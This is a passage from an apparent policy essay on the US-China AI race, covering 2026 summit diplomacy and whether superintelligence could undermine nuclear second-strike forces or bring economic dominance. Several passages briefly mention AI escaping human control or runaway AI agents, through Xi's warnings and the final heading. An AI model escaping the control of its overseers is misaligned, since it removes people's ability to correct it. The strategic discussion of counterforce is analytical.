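The gap between the United States and China is as wide in spending as in chips, so if China is racing to build AGI, it is doing so with far less money. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for their main Chinese counterparts. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out money from government funds.

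Given its shortage of chips, China should be further behind than six or seven months. Heffernan reports the Institute for Progress's explanation that a 16-fold American advantage in computing power for training should produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies recover roughly half of it through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. China has rejected American accusations that its companies do this maliciously. If the explanation is right, China stays this close partly because its companies can query American models. A company that kept its best system private would cut off that help, and its lead could grow without anyone outside noticing.

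### Spreading the technology

All this measures who can build the best model, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks is the less important contest. As Jackson describes Ding's view, countries sprint to some very advanced AI and then run a marathon to spread it through their economies, and the benefits build up over the marathon. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding drew on the industrial revolutions. Before 1914 Germany led the world in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the day, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it had more engineers who could bring new machine tools into ordinary factories.

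Jackson adds to Ding's account by arguing that wide adoption of AI also brings more accidents, from leaked data to failures that spread through infrastructure. A country that adopts AI later but manages those risks better could benefit more.

Some American analysts think that China is already winning the long-term AI race. An article in The Cipher Brief cites the more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, the more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and China's 54% share of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how factories that use AI produce data that companies can use to improve their models, a process that American chip controls do little to interrupt.

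None of these figures compares how much American and Chinese businesses use AI. Download counts do not show whether anyone does useful work with a model, and many industrial robots contain little AI. Ding himself argued in 2023 that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. So someone can accept his theory and still expect the United States to win.

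Ding's theory is also based on technologies that people had to learn to use. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, partly because engineers had to work out how. An AI system that could do the engineers' work might spread much faster, and a state that wanted it for a cyberattack on a rival's missile forces would not have to spread it through the economy. His case is therefore weaker for the superintelligence that the coercion argument is about than for AI that resembles earlier technologies.

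### Who tells the story of a race

Some critics think talk of a race is itself dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, even before there was a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence did not show China racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to build it.

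*When the Chips Are Down*, a study released in April 2026 by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examined who spread the arms-race story in Washington. One co-author sets out the evidence in the Transformer article. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited China's progress when it called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Scale AI won a defence contract worth $249 million in 2022, and the data company Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI war". Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay on the race in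 2024 and soon afterwards started an investment fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

Schmidt and Wang, who warned of a race, also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known account of how it might end in sabotage.

Officials have also used the arms-race story to support opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify restricting chip exports, and the Trump administration used it to justify loosening the rules on American companies. This suggests that officials sometimes use it to defend what they already want to do. A China specialist quoted in the article called it an open secret that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done.

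The evidence shows that the companies had motive and opportunity, but not that they caused the policies. Officials had their own reasons to worry after Beijing announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The chip controls also cost American chipmakers sales in China, so the industry did not gain from everything the arms-race story brought about. And a person who profits from a claim can still be right about it. The critics have a stronger argument in what China has spent and built, and the figures on investment and computing power mostly support them.

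Defenders of the word "race" can reply that a race exists if each side acts as though it does. Germany was building battleships more slowly in 1909 than the Admiralty feared, but it still had to take into account the eight that Britain ordered. Something similar may be happening with chips. Washington restricted exports partly because it feared a Chinese lead, which gave Beijing a much stronger reason to build an industry that did not depend on the United States. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he worries that racing could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent.

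So far, the idea of an AI arms race fits the United States better than China. American companies and officials openly say they are racing, and they spend accordingly. China is competing hard in chips, robots and cheap models, but it may be content to stay a few months behind at the frontier. The coercion argument requires only that China fear what an American lead could become, whether or not it is racing. Anthropic has publicly argued that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation. That might worry a Chinese official who had been comfortable with being six months behind.

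## What Washington and Beijing say about the other's lead

Officials in both countries often talk about AI, mostly in connection with jobs, exports, safety rules and chips. For the coercion argument's first premise to hold, a government must specifically believe that a rival's superintelligence would endanger its survival. American leaders say they must beat China, while Chinese leaders say that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should cooperate.

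### American plans and slogans

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). Congress has not created one, and companies are still the ones racing to build AGI. The closest government programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It uses the Energy Department's supercomputers and data to build AI for scientific research.

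The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The plan said that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It proposed fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more exports to allies. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), which favours a harder policy towards Beijing, counted two mentions of China in the plan and criticised it for lacking geopolitical perspective. The scarcity of mentions is also evidence that the administration did not expect a Chinese superintelligence to end American independence. If it had, it would have had reason to say more about China, even in a document written largely for industry.

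Dodge and Hochberg make a similar complaint about the National Security Strategy of November 2025, which dwells on China as an economic challenge. Trump's first administration, by contrast, had treated China as one of the main powers trying to overturn the existing order. In its 2026 defence strategy, the Pentagon raised the prospect of "a decent peace" that China could "accept and live under". Dodge and Hochberg think this hope is baseless. Whether or not they are right, officials do not usually write this way about an enemy they think may soon be able to disarm them.

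The language grew more heated in September 2026. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development, and a group of Democrats had asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess and pass AI safeguards. Johnson replied that hurried rules would make the United States "lose the race to China, and that is a threat to every single American", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. On 14 September Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that only China was happy about, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

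Taken literally, Trump's slogan comes close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but he did not say what the winner would get. All three men were also speaking during a domestic argument about regulation, in which China was a convenient reason to oppose it. Leia Wang, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the American government does think AI is risky, but that its leaders' first concern about China is technological competition.

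Trump also says the United States is winning easily. In August he called it "way ahead of number two", according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). In late September he told reporters that the lead was at least a year, maybe a year and a half, and some people said two. He added that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that whoever is ahead should not open their work to those behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

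Tests of public models put the American lead closer to seven or eight months. Trump's figure could still be right, because he did not say what he was measuring and American companies have stronger models that they have not released. A president who believes he is a year or more ahead has little reason to fear a Chinese superintelligence soon, but Chinese officials who believe him have more reason to fear an American one.

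### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

According to the White House, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Trump's reason was that the word "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake.

The change makes American statements easy to misread, because official use of SI now covers everything that AI did, including ordinary chatbots. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in November that "whoever wins SI wins", which was his September slogan with a new abbreviation. The remark does not show that he meant machines far better than people at nearly everything. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used SI for the Chinese models that he blamed for current cyberattacks. Chinese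 state media have not adopted the term. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) still had Xi talking about artificial intelligence.

### Chinese plans and warnings

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted civilian research to benefit the armed forces. Its best-known target for 2030 was a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan, which suggests that it did not expect one breakthrough to decide everything.

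Since then Beijing has put much of its diplomatic effort into rules and institutions for AI. In July 2025, days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang released a Chinese plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn, saying the body could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States had rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. Asia Times (2026) reported that by July 2026 China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones.

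Dodge and Hochberg think China wants international controls because it is behind. In their view, Beijing would expect the United States to obey the rules while Chinese companies ignored them, so that everyone else slowed down as China sped up. They infer this mainly from China's record on trade agreements and from how Germany and the Soviet Union behaved under earlier arms treaties. This is not direct evidence of Chinese intentions about AI, and a government that only wanted customers and influence in poorer countries would make much the same proposals.

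Xi's warnings in 2026 have been about AI escaping control. In June he warned of a "loss of control" over the technology, and in July he said that countries had to work together to keep it under human control. He repeated this to Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he acknowledged that the two countries might compete over AI but said they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other".

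Ten days earlier the Foreign Ministry had answered a more hostile American argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the United States and its partners to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down. The ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global AI governance. The reply, as CBS News quoted it, objected to Americans calling China a threat but did not call the American lead a threat to China.

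Wang told CBS News that China's government has also rejected calls to slow down, which it sees as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". That rejection is hard to reconcile with two arguments. If Dodge and Hochberg were right that Beijing wants to slow everyone else, one might expect it to have encouraged the American executives who were asking for a slowdown. And under the coercion argument, the state that is behind presses for a halt. But Amodei had tied the slowdown to a large and lasting American lead, so Beijing may have been refusing to stay behind. It might respond differently to a halt that restricted the leader more than the follower.

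### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

The best-known case of an American AI system alarming Chinese officers is AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The next year it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, about two months before the State Council issued its AI plan.

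Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, studied how its officers and strategists wrote about AI in those years. Many saw AlphaGo's victory as a turning point. Go rewards long-range planning, and they thought a machine that could master it might also help command a war. Some expected a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moved too fast for human commanders to follow. They worried about falling a generation behind the United States, whose Defense Department was then promoting autonomous systems to preserve its military edge.

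Chinese military observers also saw AlphaGo as a display of American state power, although a private company in Britain had built it to play Go. The Pentagon's public enthusiasm for AI may have encouraged that view. The mistake matters because American companies still lead the field and announce their results publicly. A laboratory trying to impress investors could convince Chinese planners that the US government was close to a new weapon.

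The episode is weak evidence for the coercion argument, though. These authors wrote in professional journals and newspapers, where officers argue for budgets and favourite projects as well as for doctrine, and the party leadership does not necessarily share their views. They were thinking about faster command and better weapons, not about superintelligence. China responded by investing in its own AI, and did not threaten the United States or ask it to stop.

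### How far Chinese leaders believe in superintelligence

Some official language suggests that China's leadership takes very capable AI seriously. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators disagree about whether the phrase means artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's sense or just general-purpose AI, a system like ChatGPT that does many tasks. The statement is evidence of concern about AGI only under the first reading, since under the second the Politburo was commenting on chatbots, which had become famous a few months earlier.

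Xi's warnings about loss of control are similarly ambiguous. They could refer to superintelligence, or to something like an AI agent shutting down a power network because somebody gave it a badly worded instruction. Some Chinese scientists clearly do mean the larger danger. CBS News quoted a paper in which Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, warned that the "hidden danger of human extinction" was growing daily. He is a prominent researcher, but he does not speak for the government.

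Chinese policy emphasises ordinary uses of AI. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI devices and agents: over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Rendall and colleagues add that the world does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. The government would probably have stopped these releases if it thought the models were close to a decisive weapon.

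This evidence shows that China has no open crash programme more clearly than it shows what Xi privately expects. He could believe that superintelligence is possible and still think it is 20 years off, or that a country with few advanced chips does better to invest in factories and copy the leading country later.

Believing that runaway AI is dangerous would also not mean fearing the United States. The coercion argument supposes that rivals fear a superintelligence under the leading state's control. Xi has been warning about one that escapes human control, which could come from a Chinese laboratory as easily as from an American one. Beijing could still want an American project stopped for that reason, since a system that escaped its makers in California might harm China too. But Washington has the same reason to stop, so fear of runaway AI is a better basis for negotiation than fear of conquest.

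### The meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI came up each time. After the first meeting, in Beijing in mid-May, the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed. Bessent, speaking on the sidelines, said in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead". A few days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House did not confirm one, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

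The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the official American account of Trump and Xi's meeting in Beijing, opens with "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two sides' statements and concluded that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Specialists disagreed about whether the meeting had achieved anything on technology. The sociologist Junmin Wang called it "almost unfruitful" on science and technology in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought it had helped to move AI into a more practical framework for strategic talks.

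By July the two sides were planning the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent had said that Washington could risk talking because it was ahead. Both explanations are self-serving, so neither is strong evidence of the reason for the talks.

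At their September summit in Washington, the two governments established a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders wanted to make good use of the AI dialogue and prevent misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

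On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

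If the channel works, it could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would do less to ease the fear behind the coercion argument. Bessent described it as a way to report serious incidents, and a laboratory could get steadily closer to superintelligence without having one.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader but vaguer than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described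 the new agreement in a television interview and did not say what counts as major or how either side would check compliance. Global Times reported Xi's contribution more generally, as a call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

Frudd reported that after the meeting Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent treated the agreement as separate from the competition, and said the United States had to stay ahead because its own laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A new American rule on chips took effect on the day the presidents met. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese academic, said in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's aim in all three meetings had been "to keep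 dragging things out and keep talking".

### Whether either government has called it a matter of survival

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to a statement about survival in early 2026, when he told a business audience in Dallas that the country was in "an existential battle to maintain and accelerate technological dominance" (*Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent's Remarks Before the Economic Club*). He was talking about AI, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing together, and he mentioned neither China nor superintelligence in that passage. Later in the speech, he named a major cyber incident in the financial system and the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan as the most significant risks.

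House Speaker Johnson described losing the race as a "threat to every single American," which could mean anything from lower wages to conquest. He does not speak for the administration.

Chinese officials have complained about American dominance and about Americans who call China a threat. In these statements, they have not said that an American superintelligence would endanger the party's rule or the country's existence. Delaney estimated a chance of about 70% that Beijing would expect something close to that as superintelligence approached. Chinese leaders' present silence does not refute his estimate, but their statements do not support it either. Independent analysts have examined the possibility further than officials have. In *Sharper* (2026), CNAS, a Washington think tank, introduces a report by Jacob Stokes on how AGI could change the rivalry, a question that it says has had comparatively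 little rigorous study.

A government's silence about a rival's lead is weak evidence that it is unafraid, because a frightened government may not want its rival to know. In September 1946 Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, but he had been worried enough a year earlier to order a crash programme to build one.

Actions are harder to fake than statements, and so far neither government is acting as if its survival were at stake. Stalin gave his atomic bomb project first call on scarce money, scientists and materials soon after a war that had ruined much of the country. China spends a fraction of what American companies spend on AI, and it has turned away some of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let it buy. A government that expected the race to be over in two years would probably have bought them, though one preparing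 for a long contest might well refuse and build its own. Rendall and colleagues take the sale of those chips as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Washington has since tightened its chip rules, but Bessent said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

The fear that the first premise requires may therefore not have formed yet in either government as a whole, but it could form quickly. American officials took about a year to go from calling a Chinese bomb intolerable to deciding that they could live with it. A sufficiently alarming demonstration of AI could move Chinese leaders in the opposite direction in less time, since AlphaGo's victory in a board game was enough to influence their thinking.

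## Whether superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest

Neither government is yet acting as if the other's AI threatened its survival. Whether either should do so as superintelligence gets closer depends on how much power a lead in AI would bring. The fear is that AI systems will take over AI research and a small lead will grow into a large one. The leading state could then use its lead to develop new weapons or gain overwhelming economic power, until it could disregard its rivals' threats of nuclear retaliation.

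A state might be able to subdue its adversaries even while their nuclear deterrents still work, an advantage Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance." A cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure might provide it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also negate those deterrents, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

Only a strategic monopoly would amount to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and they doubt this is technically possible. If the United States had only subnuclear dominance, China might lose a war over Taiwan but could still threaten American cities if the United States tried to overthrow its government. The coercion argument's first premise is about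 survival, so it depends heavily on whether superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.

### How a lead could grow

A seven-month lead in AI is modest at the present rate of progress, but it would matter more if progress sped up. Eth and Davidson, whose estimates Sytsma (2026) uses in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, estimated that software improvements have the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. They thought that automating AI research might shorten this to one or two months. At the present pace, a seven-month lead in software is equivalent to having a little over twice as much computing power. It would be equivalent to about 11 times as much if the doubling time fell to two months, and 128 times as much if it fell to one.

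On current evidence, progress is about as likely as not to speed up that much. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. In this model, an explosion requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to use less computing power on the tasks it already does, and fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. Based on recent trends, Tadepalli found that AI's abilities are probably growing fast enough, but that its efficiency growth is borderline. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

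Ideas may also get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a number, r, for the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder by more than it helps, and progress slows. The limited data suggest that r is high enough for an explosion. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, a software explosion looks impossible.

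### Finding, blocking or silencing a rival's weapons

A nuclear deterrent depends on a second strike, the ability to hit back after an attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained how a state might take that ability away from a rival. It could destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the rival launched. They think AI would help with each of these, but probably not enough to eliminate a rival's second strike.

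Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of sea, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for surface wakes, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could still lose most of its large cities.

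Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which move between hiding places. Finding these trucks is a more promising problem for AI, because the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can review. Narrowing the search would also reduce the area an attacker had to bombard. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving, none of which requires advanced AI.

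Missile defence has to track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, so an attacker can add targets faster than the defender can add interceptors. Even a defence that stopped every missile would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, and a desperate state could try to smuggle a bomb into a city.

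Interference with command systems is the hardest part to judge from outside, because governments keep the weaknesses secret. AI has already made hacking easier, and a cyberattack might delay an order to fire while other forces hunted for the weapons. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and some retaliation does not need a new order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead.

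The political scientist James Fearon reached a similar conclusion in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. His main objection is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together the first time, against an opponent trying to mislead the attacker. A superintelligence could simulate the strike, but it would have to guess what the opponent had hidden, so it could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

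Fearon also objects to assuming that a future AI could do anything physics allows. Someone who assumes this can answer every proposed countermeasure by imagining a more capable AI, even one that brainwashes the rival's generals, and no policy could guard against such an AI. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence would struggle to do. For example, it could not predict which of two plans a general would choose if the general decided by tossing a coin in private.

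### Why a disarming strike must be almost perfect

Suppose that a state has 300 nuclear weapons and that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Weapons expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

An attacker who destroys 99% of the 300 weapons should therefore expect to be hit by about three. But real failures would be correlated, since one hidden flaw in the attacker's software might let most of the weapons survive together. For any given average number of survivors, this correlation makes complete success more likely, but a failed strike could bring retaliation from almost the whole arsenal.

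*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how likely complete success must be for a first strike to be worthwhile. Leaving out the cost of the strike itself, that probability must exceed D/(V + D), where V is the value of success to the attacker and D is the damage from retaliation. If D is 100 times V, the attacker needs a chance above 99%, and if D is 1,000 times V, above 99.9%.

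The formula assumes that a state is safe if it does not strike. A government that expected to be attacked within days would weigh the strike against being attacked, and might accept much worse odds. American war planners have also long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and on that view a strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal would have some value. Most academic specialists disagree, and think no president would risk even a few nuclear explosions in American cities.

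### Whether a fast enough leader could do it anyway

The sceptics assume that the defender will have time to respond. During parts of the Cold War the Soviet Union was slow to respond, and from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well, though never well enough to destroy them all. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that rivals have kept their deterrents only because technology moved slowly enough for them to adapt. They might not have time to adapt if a leading state's AI did decades of weapons research in a year.

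Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has lasted because disarming a rival was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. That advantage would reverse if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival had no such AI. The state with the AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, radar satellites to look for submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. Pimpale thinks AI could cut military costs tenfold by the mid-2030s.

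Pimpale's own figures do not quite support a tenfold fall in costs. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of building the rockets would also have to drop by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale replies that parts are expensive mainly because of the design and testing behind them. A device that satellites use to find their bearings can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. This argument is plausible for electronics but less so for fuel, metal and launches.

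A rival would also see the satellites and interceptors going up, and would have years to add warheads or find other ways to deliver them. Winter-Levy thinks less visible advances are more dangerous. If the United States suddenly became much better at interpreting data it already collects, China might not know that its missile trucks could be found. Even then, an American president would have to trust an untested system enough to start a nuclear war based on its output.

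A superintelligence is therefore more likely to weaken a large nuclear arsenal than to make it useless. The risk is greatest if the intelligence explosion is fast, the advance is hard to see and the rival's arsenal is small or badly run.

### When an economic lead lasts

A state might dominate the rest by becoming vastly richer, without disarming anyone. Sytsma's study, published by RAND in February 2026, models a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have for running it. The follower tends to close the gaps by imitating and investing, but three feedback loops can widen them. Better AI may speed up AI research. Wide use may produce experience that improves the AI, which then spreads further. And the leader may spend its extra income on hardware that the follower cannot afford.

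The lead lasts if the feedback loops are stronger than the forces closing the gaps. When hardware is plentiful, the strength of the loop between use and quality depends on how strongly wider use improves the technology (β) and how strongly better technology widens its use (ρ). Without the loop, the quality and usage gaps would close at yearly rates of λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub>. The leader pulls away if βρ is greater than λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are each 0.9 and both gaps would otherwise close at 20% a year, so the lead grows because 0.81 is greater than 0.04. In another, βρ is only 0.005 (0.05 × 0.1) and the gaps would otherwise close at 25% a year, so the follower catches up because 0.005 is less than 0.0625.

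Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of three months to two years. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead faded. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the leader was only about 30% richer on average, but the gap was set to keep growing. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

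Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, which in this model means that a lead in AI quality feeds on itself. Sytsma drew the number that determines whether this happens evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, and any value above zero produces an explosion, so about five-eighths of the runs had one built in. Nearly four-fifths of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the others. The share of all runs that reached the gap, about half, therefore depends on the range he chose. It is not a forecast, and Sytsma does not present it as one. The simulations are better evidence that a lead is unlikely to become overwhelming within 20 years unless AI research feeds on itself.

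Sytsma's results also suggest that a follower that wants to interfere should do so early. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slowed the leader's research and hardware supply, starting once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The medium version prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of cases without an explosion, but in only 6% with one.

The model leaves out war, alliances and AI that escapes control, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. It also doesn't cover whether the richer state could force the poorer one to obey. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and still cannot make it do much against its will. Fearon explains this by comparing conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which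 states bid by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor government fighting to stay in power may bid more than a rich one with less at stake.

A government can fall without an invasion, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to countering propaganda or a failing economy. North Korea's leaders can stay in power in a poor and isolated country, but China's might not be able to. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could persuade a whole population of one view, and expects more distrust and division instead. Division alone might frighten a ruling party that depends on controlling information. A large economic lead could also threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent, because a state 100 times as rich as its rival could afford the satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes even if AI did not make them cheap.

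### Copying and stealing

All of this assumes that the leader keeps its lead. Chinese companies have so far stayed within months of American ones, partly by training on the answers of American models. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to eliminate any advantage quickly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

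The United States would keep an advantage even if China stole one of its models. It has bought about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, so it could run about seven copies of the model for each Chinese one. In a newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma similarly argues that DeepSeek's efficient models narrowed the gap in ability but not the gaps in use and infrastructure. A stolen model would also fall behind quickly during an intelligence explosion. If software improved twofold every month, a three-month-old copy would be behind by a factor of eight.

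A state that steals or imitates the leader's AI may not need to match the leader to keep its deterrent. It has to spoil the leader's plan for a disarming strike, which is much easier than carrying one out. An older AI, or fewer copies of one, might be good enough to design decoys, repair weaknesses in command networks and warn of what the leader's AI could probably do. Theft and imitation would therefore do more to prevent a strategic monopoly than to prevent economic dominance. They would do least if the leader kept its best model private and well guarded, and if the intelligence explosion was over before anyone could steal the result.

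### The danger that the leader loses control

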